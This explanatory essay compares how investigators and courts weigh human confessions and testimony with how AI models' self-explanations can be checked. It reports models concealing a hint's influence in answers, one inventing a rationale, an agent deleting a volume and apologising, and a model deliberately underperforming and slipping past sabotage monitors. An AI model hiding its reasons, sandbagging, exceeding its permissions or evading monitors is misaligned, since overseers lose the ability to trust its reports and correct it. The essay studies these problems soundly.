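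| Reviewer | Flagged answers that showed the trained habit | Wrongly flagged clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 0% |
| An ordinary model of the same type | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The model with the best adapter | 96.6% | 4.7% |

In this test, the best adapter was about 20 times as likely to flag an affected answer as a clean one. The ordinary model served as an outside observer, and the gap between its results and the adapter's suggests that the adapter used information inside the trained model. But the ordinary model wasn't trained as a reviewer, so the adapter's practice may explain part of the gap. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts.

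### Confession training and immunity

OpenAI's design resembles the immunity that a prosecutor can give a witness. Immunity removes one reason to stay silent, much as a separate reward removes the penalty for admitting a bad answer. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may compel a witness to incriminate himself if it cannot use his testimony, or evidence derived from it, to convict him. The government can still prosecute him with evidence it obtained independently, and can charge him with perjury if he lies.

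A witness may have other reasons to stay silent. Prosecutors gave Harris this kind of immunity before Williamson's trial, but he refused to testify even after the judge held him in contempt. He had said that he feared Williamson, and immunity did not protect him from that danger. Confession training tries to change the model's habit of reporting rather than offer it a bargain when it is questioned. After training, the model will probably confess or not according to that habit, even though nobody is scoring the report.

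Immunity also differs from confession training in its rewards. It protects a witness from having his words used against him, but it doesn't reward him for them. A model in confession training can earn one reward for cheating successfully and another for admitting it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the wrongdoer turns himself in and keeps the proceeds. That arrangement would be intolerable for a human thief, but it is useful in training because penalizing the admission would teach the model to hide the cheating.

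A court can enforce a grant of immunity, but a developer can change its training at any time. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may lose their value if a developer uses them to train away bad behaviour, because this would favour both models that behave well and models that misbehave and lie about it. An investigator who relies on a trained confession should ask the developer whether earlier confessions ever affected how it trained the model's conduct.

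## Judge what consistency, detail and demeanour show

An investigator often has to judge a statement before she has any other evidence to compare it with. She can then go only by the statement and the person giving it, such as whether he hesitates, how much detail he offers and whether his story stays the same. In hundreds of experiments, psychologists have found little support for judgements of demeanour and only modest support for judgements of detail, though many people are sure they can spot a liar this way.

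### Lie detection from demeanour

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges made their decisions in real time, without training or equipment. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time.

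The judges tended to believe the speakers. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Since they also called 39% of the true statements lies, they were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true. A jury would be wrong to give such a judgement any real weight.

People who saw only video images of the speaker were worse at detecting lies than people who read a transcript. The experiments did not show that people who could both see and hear the speaker did any better than the readers. Speakers also looked more deceptive when they had a strong motive to be believed. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people picture a liar as tormented by guilt and fear, and an honest person with a lot to lose can look tormented too.

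Many of these experiments used small lies in which the speaker had nothing to lose, so they may underestimate how well a detective can tell whether a murder suspect is lying. Bond and DePaulo also point out that the judges' small advantage over chance is larger than most effects in social psychology. The advantage is real across thousands of judgements, but it is little help to an investigator who has to decide about one person.

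*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, concluded that people detect lies poorly mainly because the real signs of lying are weak, rather than because they rely on false ones such as a shifting gaze. Teaching people to ignore the false signs therefore cannot help much. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, are more pessimistic. They cite a simulation which found that even if people could not use any sign to spot a lie, the published data would look much the same if journals had slightly favoured positive results. Some researchers still hope to find a reliable nonverbal sign, but they agree that nobody has one now. American courts nevertheless tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour.

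### Detail that someone could check

Researchers have had more success detecting lies from what people say. Liars tend to give less detail, partly because inventing it is hard and partly because they want to keep the story simple. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, the best-known method based on this, trained assessors score a statement on 19 features, such as unexpected complications and unprompted corrections. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reports that criminal courts in several Western European countries accept expert assessments that include this method.

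True statements score higher than false ones on average, but the scores overlap heavily. Brennen and Magnussen report that an assessor who set the pass mark high enough to catch 95% of lies would also reject 75% of true statements. If she lowered it until she rejected only 1% of true statements, she would catch fewer than 9% of lies. A detail that a detective fed to the suspect would score the same as one the suspect remembered.

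A newer method, the verifiability approach, counts only details that an investigator could check. If a suspect says she was on the number 25 bus, an investigator can look for other passengers and perhaps camera footage. If she says she was alone in her kitchen, there may be nothing to check. Liars know that details make a story more convincing, but also that someone may look into them, so we should expect liars to leave out the checkable ones.

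Across 14 studies, Vrij and colleagues found that honest speakers gave more checkable details than liars, by a moderate 0.42 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve in both groups, the best possible cutoff would classify about 58% of speakers correctly, barely better than the people who judged by demeanour. Brennen and Magnussen add that most of the studies were small, that the method's inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody had shown the method working outside the laboratory. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* reports that telling people beforehand that investigators will look for checkable details can improve the method's accuracy.

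Counting details also penalises honest people who spent the evening alone. An investigator will learn much more by treating the details as leads, for example by asking for the bus's camera footage.

### The strategic use of evidence

An investigator who holds some evidence can use it to test the account. In the strategic use of evidence, a technique developed mainly by the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Maria Hartwig, the investigator withholds the evidence until the source has committed to a version of events.

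Suppose someone stole a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police have found a customer's fingerprints on the briefcase. The detective first asks the customer to describe his visit in his own words. Without mentioning the fingerprints, she then asks about the part of the shop where the briefcase stood and whether he touched anything there. These questions rule out innocent explanations he might otherwise give later. She reveals the evidence only after asking them, starting with a vague description and making it more exact.

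The method works because guilty and innocent people usually handle such questions differently. An innocent customer who moved the briefcase to reach a shelf has no reason to hide that he touched it, and will probably mention it. The thief doesn't know what evidence the police have, so he is tempted to leave any contact with the briefcase out of his story. If the detective had begun with the fingerprints, the thief could have said that he moved the briefcase to reach the shelf.

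Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed one student about a theft of this kind. Half of the students had committed it. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85.4% of the students correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained trainees, although both groups had the same evidence. If the trained group's errors were split evenly between guilty and innocent students, they were nearly six times as likely to judge a thief guilty as to judge an innocent student guilty.

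Brennen and Magnussen consider disclosing the evidence late and gradually, after the suspect has given a free account, the best general advice available. But one successful experiment does not give an error rate for police work. The evidence in a real case may be wrong, and an honest witness may have forgotten the briefcase. Someone may also lie about being in the shop to hide that he was meeting a lover there. A contradiction between statement and evidence shows that one of them is wrong, and the investigator still has to find out which and why.

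### Asylum claims in American and European law

Asylum officers have to judge a story on its own merits. A refugee must show that he fears persecution and has good grounds for the fear. Often he alone can describe what happened to him, and police who torture people seldom give them proof of it. The officer may know the general conditions in the refugee's country but be unable to check anything about his arrest.

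In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 sets out what an immigration judge may consider. She looks at all the circumstances, which may include:

- the applicant's demeanour, candour and responsiveness to questions;
- whether the account is plausible;
- whether his written and oral statements agree with themselves and with each other, given the circumstances in which he made them;
- whether they agree with other evidence, including the State Department's reports on the country;
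- any inaccuracy or falsehood, even one that does not go "to the heart" of his claim.

The Act also covers corroboration. An applicant's testimony can be enough by itself if the judge finds it credible, persuasive and specific. But even when she finds him credible, she may ask for supporting evidence, which he must provide unless he does not have it and cannot reasonably obtain it. Suppose he says that police beat him after a demonstration and that he later told his brother. If the brother lives in Chicago, the judge can reasonably expect a letter from him. She has much less reason to expect records from a hospital that the same police control.

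*Garland v. Ming Dai* (2021) shows why the Act separates credible testimony from persuasive testimony. Ming Dai, a Chinese citizen, said police had beaten and jailed him when he tried to stop them from forcing his wife to have an abortion. He had left out that his wife and daughter had travelled to America with him and then gone home. When an asylum officer pressed him about this, he said he had stayed because he had no job in China and wanted a good environment for his child. A federal appeals court reasoned that it had to accept his account because the immigration authorities had never expressly found him untruthful. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and added that an agency can treat testimony as credible and still find that other evidence outweighs it.

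European Union law addresses the same difficulty but is more specific about when an applicant can do without documents. Under Article 4(5) of the 2011 Qualification Directive, unsupported parts of his story need no confirmation if he has made a genuine effort to support his claim, handed over what he has and explained what is missing. His statements must also be coherent and plausible and must not conflict with what is known about his country. He must have applied as early as possible, unless he had good reason for delay, and be credible in general. A regulation that replaced the directive in July 2026 keeps a similar rule.

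Some of these conditions concern the applicant's conduct, which an officer can judge more easily than his face, but they can also mislead her. A man may delay out of shame or distrust of officials. In *A, B and C* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may not disbelieve an applicant about his sexual orientation merely because he did not mention it at the first opportunity.

### Why honest accounts change

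Both systems value consistency, which seems reasonable because two incompatible statements cannot both be true, but honest people contradict themselves too. In 2002 the psychologists Jane Herlihy and Peter Scragg and the psychiatrist Stuart Turner published a study of 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia who already had permission to stay in Britain, so they had no obvious reason to lie. The researchers interviewed each refugee twice, asking the same questions about one traumatic event and one ordinary event.

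Discrepancies between the two interviews were common, and more so in details the refugees considered peripheral than in those they considered central. Among refugees with severe post-traumatic stress, the number of discrepancies rose with the time between interviews. An applicant who waits years for a hearing may therefore look less reliable because of the delay.

The American rule fits badly with these findings because it lets a judge rely on an inconsistency in a minor detail, the kind that honest refugees produced most often. Suppose the man beaten after the demonstration first says that the police held him for five days, and later says seven. If he remembers mainly the beating, the change is weak evidence that he invented the arrest. It would be much harder to explain if he first said that the police arrested him and later said that they arrested only his brother.

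A consistent story is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Granhag and his colleague Leif Strömwall have argued that liars try to repeat what they said before, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time and so add, drop and alter details. In their experiments, liars were often as consistent as people telling the truth. A discrepancy may be only a mistranslated date, so an officer should ask the applicant to explain it before relying on it. EU procedure requires her to give him that opportunity.

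### Fluency, contrition and confidence in a model

The reasons for judging a person's account by its consistency and detail mostly don't apply to a language model. A person who invents a story has to think it up and remember it, and the strain may leave the story thin. A model generates a false explanation word by word, just as it does a true one, and the earlier part of the story stays in the text it works from. A smooth, detailed answer is therefore no harder for it to produce when the answer is false.

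Apologies and a confident tone are no more reliable as signs, since training may have rewarded both. The two versions of the model that Atkinson and colleagues trained were equally confident, but only the later one was accurate.

Details are still useful when someone can check them, such as an agent's report that it ran a test at 14:07. Holding back evidence can also help test an agent's account, but only if the evidence is missing from the agent's context, such as a server log it hasn't been shown. An agent that still has its transcript can read the commands there and fit its account to them, just as a suspect could prepare his story if the detective left the case file on the table.

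### Reasoning written before the act

A model's chain of thought has a clear advantage over the explanation it later gives its owner, because the model writes the chain of thought before it acts, so neither the outcome nor an angry question can shape it. The chain of thought can also influence what the model does, since the model continues from that text. If the PocketOS agent had written in its reasoning, before running the command, that the volume belonged to staging, that would be much better evidence of a mistake than the same claim in its apology.

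A model's chain of thought resembles a diary entry from the morning of a crime. The diary predates the police interview, but the writer may have left something out or written it for a reader. A chain of thought can have the same problems. Researchers test how much it leaves out by deliberately giving the model a reason for its answer and checking whether the text mentions that reason.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large test of this kind on 12 models that their developers have released for others to run, using 498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from virology to graduate-level physics. Each model answered each question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. In different versions of the hint, he claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that the automatic grading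 key listed it as correct, or that it came from an answer key someone had accessed without authorisation. He also tested versions in which he hid the answer in data attached to the question, or reordered the choices so that it always came first.

He counted a hint as influential if the model changed its first answer to the one the hint suggested. This happened in 10,276 cases, excluding the reordered questions. Since only the hint had changed between the two runs, it very probably caused the switch. The remaining question was whether the model admitted that the hint had influenced it.

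In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched separately for words such as "professor" or "unauthorized" in the reasoning and in the answer shown to the user. This analysis used a slightly different set of 10,506 cases.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
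| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was an extreme case. It mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93.0% of 819 cases and in its answers in 0.0%. This may not be systematic concealment, because many of its answers were a single letter, which left no room to mention the hint. DeepSeek-R1 usually answered in sentences and often named the hint there. The difference between the two models may partly reflect how much they write for the user.

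Some of the longer answers are harder to excuse. On a question about urinary catheters in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1 argued for answer B in its reasoning, but the hint pointed to D. The model chose D and told the user that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits on the catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its reasoning that it would not state openly that an answer was false. Young found such examples by reading just over 60 cases, so they show that omission can look deliberate, but not how often it does.

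### How far the result depends on the judge

The word search shows only whether the reasoning mentioned a hint. To find out whether the models had admitted relying on it, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and judge whether the answer depended on the hint. He also used a two-stage method, in which a word search accepted the obvious mentions and a panel of three other models voted on the rest. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), he compared the methods' verdicts on the same 10,276 cases.

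| Hint | Word search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the attached data | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading key | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key accessed without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All cases | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The gap is largest for the professor hint. If a model writes that a professor favours B and then argues for B on other grounds, it has mentioned the hint without saying that the hint influenced its answer. The word search counts this as an admission, but Sonnet often did not. For this hint, the two-stage method found an admission in 883 cases where Sonnet found none, and the reverse happened in 2.

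The choice of judge can also change which model looks most candid. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the two-stage method, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% under the same two methods, whereas researchers at Anthropic had reported 39% for it in 2025. Young attributes the gap from Anthropic's figure to his more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a different standard for an admission. Nobody checked the verdicts against hand-labelled examples, so the figures do not establish which judge was right.

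These percentages cover only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so an investigator should not read any of them as the chance that a chain of thought is honest. Models may also mention hints that had no effect on them, and without knowing how often they do, she cannot calculate how strongly a mention suggests that the hint influenced the answer. But finding no mention does not rule out influence, since 11.8% of the influenced cases contained none of the words in either place.

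### Do explanations help people predict a model?

A planted hint is an unusual influence, and a model may describe its ordinary reasons better than it describes the effect of a hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

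In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, said whether he had heart disease and explained its answer. The researchers then took a real patient from the same data who differed in one or two respects, such as age. Another model, the predictor, guessed what the first model would say about this second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors.

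They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A predictor that was right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it would gain 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also helped human participants, though how much depended on how the researchers built the test cases.

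Mayne and colleagues also applied a test close to the one Nisbett and Wilson used on people. They replaced each model's explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. In all five model families, the models' own explanations were better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, and it appeared even in the Gemma models, which write no separate reasoning they could copy from. But the outside models' explanations produced gains of 28% to 33%, against 30% to 36% for the models' own, so most of the benefit came from information that an outside model could supply.

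Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although its explanation would lead a reader to expect it to go straight on again.

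Stated confidence was somewhat more informative here than its reputation suggests. In a first experiment, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped more when the model had said it was more confident. An investigator could use this to decide which of many explanations to examine first, but a correlation across thousands of medical and financial questions is weak evidence that one confident remark about a deleted database is true.

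The two lines of research are compatible because a model can describe its usual criteria well enough to make its next answer more predictable, yet omit the hint that changed the answer it is explaining. Its explanations may therefore be more useful for learning how it generally treats a kind of case than for establishing why it acted on one occasion. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested also had no clear incentive to mislead anyone, unlike an agent that has just broken a rule.

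### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers rely on the chain of thought to catch misconduct, so they also test whether a model can keep evidence of misconduct out of it. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

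OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and it reports that the model breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did. The admission runs against OpenAI's commercial interest, though outsiders cannot check it without the company's access.

For an incident review, the change matters most when the chain of thought contains nothing suspicious. If a model with a forbidden plan writes it down nine times out of ten, a clean record is good evidence that it had no such plan. A clean record is much weaker evidence if the model can leave the plan out, and an investigator can't tell from the record which kind of model produced it. Incriminating reasoning is still worth following up, because a model with better control over its reasoning had more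 opportunity to omit it.

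## Find the corroboration that courts require

Courts in several legal systems will not convict on certain self-reports alone, however steady the speaker or detailed the story. The prosecution must also produce corroboration, and the rules differ on which part of the report needs support, what kind of evidence can support it, and how strong that evidence must be. The same confession can be enough in one American state but not in another, so an investigator should find out which rule applies before she stops looking for evidence.

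### Confessions to killings that never happened

In August 1660 William Harrison, an elderly steward, went out to collect rents near Chipping Campden in Gloucestershire and did not come home. Searchers found his hat and a bloodstained collar, but no body. His servant John Perry eventually told a justice of the peace that he had helped his mother and brother rob Harrison, and that they had killed him. The authorities hanged all three Perrys in 1661. Harrison came back the following year, saying that strangers had abducted him and sold him into slavery in Turkey.

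The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2024) traces the corpus delicti rule to this case. An article for the State Bar of Arizona calls the rule's origins "murky at best", but adds that many scholars credit the case at least in part. According to Leo and his co-authors (2013), North Carolina was the first state to adopt the rule, in 1797, and every state had some version of it by 1984.

Corpus delicti, Latin for "body of the crime", means the fact that a crime took place, not a corpse. To convict a man of arson, the prosecution has to prove that a building burned, that someone set the fire unlawfully, and that he was that person. The corpus delicti normally covers the first two but not the third. If the man has confessed, the prosecution still needs some other evidence of the corpus delicti, though that evidence can be weak. Colorado's courts used to say that it need only be slight, and Harrison's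 bloodstained collar might have met that standard.

The corpus delicti rule does not protect a person who confesses to someone else's crime. Leo and his co-authors point out that in virtually all known false confessions, the crime was real and the confessor had no part in it. When Brendan Dassey confessed, nobody doubted that someone had murdered Teresa Halbach. UNC School of Government's *State v. Ballard* summarises a 2015 North Carolina case in which security footage, eyewitnesses and bullet holes proved that a robbery had taken place, but only the defendant's own words linked him to it. The court held that the rule does not apply when the confession is the only evidence of who committed the crime.

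### The goggles in *Opper*

Federal courts adopted a different test in December 1954, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Opper v. United States*. Opper, a Chicago subcontractor, supplied sun and ski goggles for Air Force survival kits. An Air Force engineer rejected the goggles in January 1951 because they departed from the specifications. Hollifield, an Air Force employee who worked on those specifications, took Opper to see the engineer and strongly urged the engineer to accept them. The goggles were recommended for acceptance within two weeks of the rejection.

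Opper later told the FBI that he had given Hollifield $1,000 in cash that April, and another $200 about two weeks afterwards. He insisted that the money was a loan to help with a mortgage and that he had never asked for anything in return. But he had taken no security or receipt, Hollifield had repaid nothing, and Opper did not know whether Hollifield owned a house.

The Supreme Court rejected prosecutors' argument that a statement needs no corroboration if the suspect makes it to clear himself, because a person under suspicion may say unreliable things whether he is admitting guilt or denying it. The government had to produce "substantial independent evidence" that tended to show the statement was trustworthy. That evidence didn't have to prove by itself that a crime had occurred (the corpus delicti), but all the evidence together had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

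The government met this test with ordinary records, which showed a telephone call from Hollifield's home to Opper on Friday 13 April, an air ticket to Chicago in Hollifield's name for Saturday, and a $1,000 cheque that Opper dated that Friday and cashed on Monday. Opper had said that Hollifield flew in on Saturday to collect the cash, and that he himself replaced the money from the bank on Monday. The government relied entirely on other evidence to prove the favour Hollifield did in return, which Opper denied requesting.

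These records support Opper's claim that he paid Hollifield, but not his claim about his motive, since a loan would have left the same cheque and ticket as a bribe. The jury had to judge the motive from the missing loan terms and from what Hollifield had done for the goggles. The Court's list of corroborating records also contains nothing about the $200, although one charge concerned a payment of that amount.

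### Corroborating a tax evader's poverty

In *Smith v. United States* (1954), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a crime with no visible damage. Smith had acquired a racing-news service late in 1945. Over the next four years, he and his wife accumulated bank accounts, property and securities, and apparently understated their income by more than $190,000. That calculation depended on their not having already been rich in 1945, and to show this the government relied on a list of assets that Smith himself had signed.

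The government can use a body to show that a murder happened without identifying the killer, but it cannot show that someone evaded tax without identifying the evader. The Court could have dropped the corroboration requirement for crimes like tax evasion. Instead, it required evidence that implicated the accused, which gives a suspected tax evader more protection than the old rule gave a suspected murderer.

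The corroboration came from official records. Smith had filed no tax returns from 1936 to 1939, and an official classed only one of his next five returns as taxable. The Court held that these records corroborated Smith's account of earning $40 a week in a liquor store during the war, and that the records and the account together corroborated the list of assets. It allowed one of Smith's statements to support another because records that did not depend on him supported the first.

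The corroboration did not have to prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, or even show that it was more likely than not. The Court wanted to guard against errors that jurors might not expect. A suspect may be unable to prove that the police coerced him or may speak in confusion under the strain of an investigation, and some people volunteer false confessions. *On "Vague Latin Phrases" and Criminal Confessions* (Thumma and Brodman, 2024) shows that federal courts still apply the requirement, although the federal evidence rule on a defendant's own statements does not mention it.

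### Ten dollars in *Parker* and $104 in *Messer*

Two North Carolina cases show how the trustworthiness approach can change a verdict. In *State v. Parker* (1985), the defendant confessed to killing and robbing Leslie Thorbs and Ray Herring. He said he had shot both men and stabbed Herring. He then tied a cinder block to Herring's leg with green clothesline, chained a concrete block to Thorbs's ankle, and put both men in the Tar River, he said. Police found the bodies as he had described them. They also found bloodstains in Thorbs's stolen car, and burned slippers and cloth in the barrel where he said he had burned them.

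He had also said that he took $10 from Herring. The confessions to murder easily satisfied the old rule, because two men in a river with gunshot wounds are plain evidence of a crime. The confession to robbing Thorbs also satisfied it, because a neighbour had found Thorbs's wallet. The confession to robbing Herring did not, because nobody could show that Herring had been carrying any money.

The state's supreme court changed the rule and upheld the conviction for robbing Herring. In cases without a possible death sentence, it no longer required separate proof of the crime if substantial independent evidence showed that the confession was trustworthy. If there was no independent proof of loss or injury, the corroboration had to be strong and had to concern essential facts. The court thought the defendant's account of the killings matched the physical evidence closely enough. A careful reviewer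 would also want to know whether the police had already recovered the bodies when he described them.

A murder conviction depended on the same question in *State v. Messer* (2017). Jessica Smith's *State v. Messer, Uncorroborated Confessions & the Corpus Delicti Rule* recounts the defendant's confession. He told police that he got a man named Billy to drive him toward Benson, asked to stop, and shot him in the head. He also said he stole $104 from Billy's wallet. Billy had died of a single gunshot wound to the head, a revolver with one spent cartridge lay at the scene, and Billy's blood was on the jacket the defendant wore when he was arrested.

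None of this evidence showed a theft. But the jury had convicted the defendant of first-degree murder for killing Billy during a robbery, so the conviction depended on proof that he took the $104. Under the old test, the confession would have been enough to prove the killing but not the robbery. The court of appeals upheld both, reasoning that the state had to corroborate the confession as a whole, not each incriminating part.

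A man who has truthfully admitted shooting someone has little reason to invent a small theft, so the court's inference is reasonable. But the blood on the jacket would have looked the same if he had taken nothing. In Reginald Harris's case, the Supreme Court required judges to examine a mixed statement remark by remark, while North Carolina allows the true remarks to support the others.

Minnesota requires independent evidence of an offence even when the defendant has confessed to it. Justia's *State v. Holl* describes the leading case, decided in 2021, in which a man had confessed to several sexual offences against his stepdaughter, including one while they were scouting for deer. The state's supreme court upheld most of his convictions but not the one for the deer-scouting incident, because there was no independent evidence of it. Prosecutors had asked the court to adopt the trustworthiness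 standard, according to Criminal Legal News' *Minnesota Supreme Court Announces Confession Must Be Corroborated*.

### When the police supply the corroboration

A trustworthiness test works badly if the confession has been contaminated, meaning that the police told the suspect the facts that later seem to confirm it. Douglas Warney confessed in 1996 to stabbing William Beason to death in New York State. At his trial, the prosecution listed at least nine details that only the killer would have known. The police said these had come from Warney. Nobody had recorded the interrogation, so the jury could only choose between his word and the detectives'. DNA tests proved him innocent in 2006.

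Leo and his co-authors consider the trustworthiness test much better than the corpus delicti rule in theory. They argue that it has not worked in practice, because courts accept very little corroboration and often cannot tell where the details came from. They want judges to hold a hearing on a confession's reliability before the jury learns of it, and to look for three signs that it is true:

- it led the police to evidence they did not have;
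- it described a very unusual feature of the crime that had not become public;
- it accurately described ordinary, unpublished details that would be hard to guess.

Evidence that the police did not already have should count most, because they cannot have told the suspect about it. In 2006, Leo and his co-authors proposed requiring such evidence for any confession without a full recording. The prosecution would also have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the police could not have made a full recording and were not to blame for its absence.

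### Wigmore's objection and the case for a fixed rule

John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence shaped American law from 1904 onwards, doubted that courts needed a fixed rule requiring corroboration. He accepted that false confessions happen, but thought that jurors' common sense and a judge's comments would guard against them well enough. In his view, a binding rule mainly gave defence lawyers a technical way to free guilty clients. He also thought that any fact could count as corroboration if it increased confidence in the confession.

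The DNA exonerations weaken his first point, because jurors' common sense did not protect innocent people whose confessions seemed to show inside knowledge. His complaint about technicalities has held up better, and two judges repeated a version of it in Colorado in 2013, arguing that a jury should weigh a confession like any other evidence.

Defenders of the corpus delicti rule reply that people still confess to crimes that never happened. Around 2000, three people in Alabama told police they had killed a newborn baby, and pleaded guilty to manslaughter. Doctors later found that the supposed mother's earlier sterilisation was still effective, so there had almost certainly been no baby. At a trial, the rule would have required prosecutors to produce independent evidence that a baby had lived and died, but the defendants' guilty pleas meant there was no trial.

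The law professor David Moran, in *In Defense of the Corpus Delicti Rule* (2003), criticised the trustworthiness standard as too malleable. *Exhuming the body of the corpus delicti rule* (2007) also defends the old rule, arguing that it serves an admirable social purpose. Their strongest cases are sudden infant deaths, where a post-mortem may be unable to distinguish smothering from natural causes. A grieving parent can accurately describe the room, the blanket and the time of night, and still falsely believe that she caused the death. Each accurate detail would make her confession look more trustworthy without showing that anyone had committed a crime.

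States remain divided over the corpus delicti rule. The Michigan Supreme Court kept it in *People v. McMahan* (1996). The Utah Supreme Court replaced it in *State v. Mauchley* (2003), partly because the rule barred a conviction even on a confession that everyone found trustworthy. The Idaho Supreme Court (2013) overruled its decisions adopting the rule, while the South Dakota Supreme Court (2015) kept it but allowed evidence of trustworthiness as an alternative. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) describes a state law that replaces the rule with a trustworthiness test for certain offences, including sexual battery.

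Even states with the old rule disagree about how to treat claims that only the confessor can make. In Minnesota, Nicholas Hill pushed a woman to the floor, choked her, and later confessed that he had intended to rape her. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2024) required independent evidence of this intention and, finding none, reversed his conviction for attempted sexual assault. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *State of Minnesota, Appellant, vs. Nicholas Lee Hill, Respondent* (2025). It held that the independent evidence only had to reasonably tend to prove that he committed the offence, and CaseMine, a legal research site, reports that it reinstated the conviction. The attack was evidence that Hill had some violent purpose, but his confession was the main evidence that the purpose was rape.

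### Accomplices and the missing link to the defendant

John Perry's confession also led to the deaths of his mother and brother, whom he had named. Lawmakers have been stricter about using a self-report against other people than about using a confession against the person who made it. Section 1111 of California's Penal Code bars a conviction on an accomplice's testimony unless other evidence tends to connect the defendant with the crime. Evidence that merely shows the crime took place is not enough.

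Suppose a getaway driver testifies that Jones robbed a jeweller. A film of a masked robber supports the driver's story but does not connect Jones with the robbery, so it does not satisfy the California rule. Evidence that Jones sold one of the stolen watches the next day would satisfy it. California courts accept evidence connecting the defendant with the crime even if it would prove little by itself, but they do not let one accomplice's word corroborate another's.

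The 1969 edition of Minnesota's laws, from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, has similar wording in its rule on accomplices, which comes shortly after the rule on confessions. A confession must be supported by evidence that someone committed the offence, but the law expressly says that such evidence is not enough to corroborate an accomplice's testimony. The legislators therefore allowed for an accomplice who describes a robbery accurately but names the wrong partner, though not for a suspect who confesses after learning about the robbery from a detective. The Revisor's *Minnesota Statutes 1945 Annotations* (1945) adds that the corroboration must not depend on the accomplice's own credibility, and its *Minnesota Statutes 1947 Annotations* (1947) that it need only tend "in some degree" to establish guilt.

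Federal courts do almost the opposite. They require corroboration for a defendant's confession to the police, but since at least *Caminetti v. United States* (1917) they have allowed juries to convict on an accomplice's testimony alone. The usual justification is that the accomplice testifies under oath and the defence can cross-examine him. Those safeguards help, but an accomplice who hopes for a shorter sentence has a clearer reason to lie than most people who confess.

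English judges once had to warn juries that it was dangerous to convict on an accomplice's uncorroborated evidence. Parliament abolished the compulsory warning in 1994. The following year, in *R v Makanjuola*, the Court of Appeal left the matter to the trial judge, who should warn the jury only if something in the evidence suggests the witness may be unreliable. English juries can also convict on a confession alone. But if the case depends largely on a confession made by a person with a mental handicap without an independent person present, the judge must warn the jury to take special caution.

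In Italy, Article 192(3) of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires judges to assess a co-defendant's statement together with other evidence that confirms its reliability. Unlike California's courts, Italian judges accept a second accomplice's statement as confirmation if the two gave their accounts independently. This matters in Mafia trials, where former members are often the only witnesses. The judges must then make sure the two have not spoken to each other or learned the same story from an investigator.

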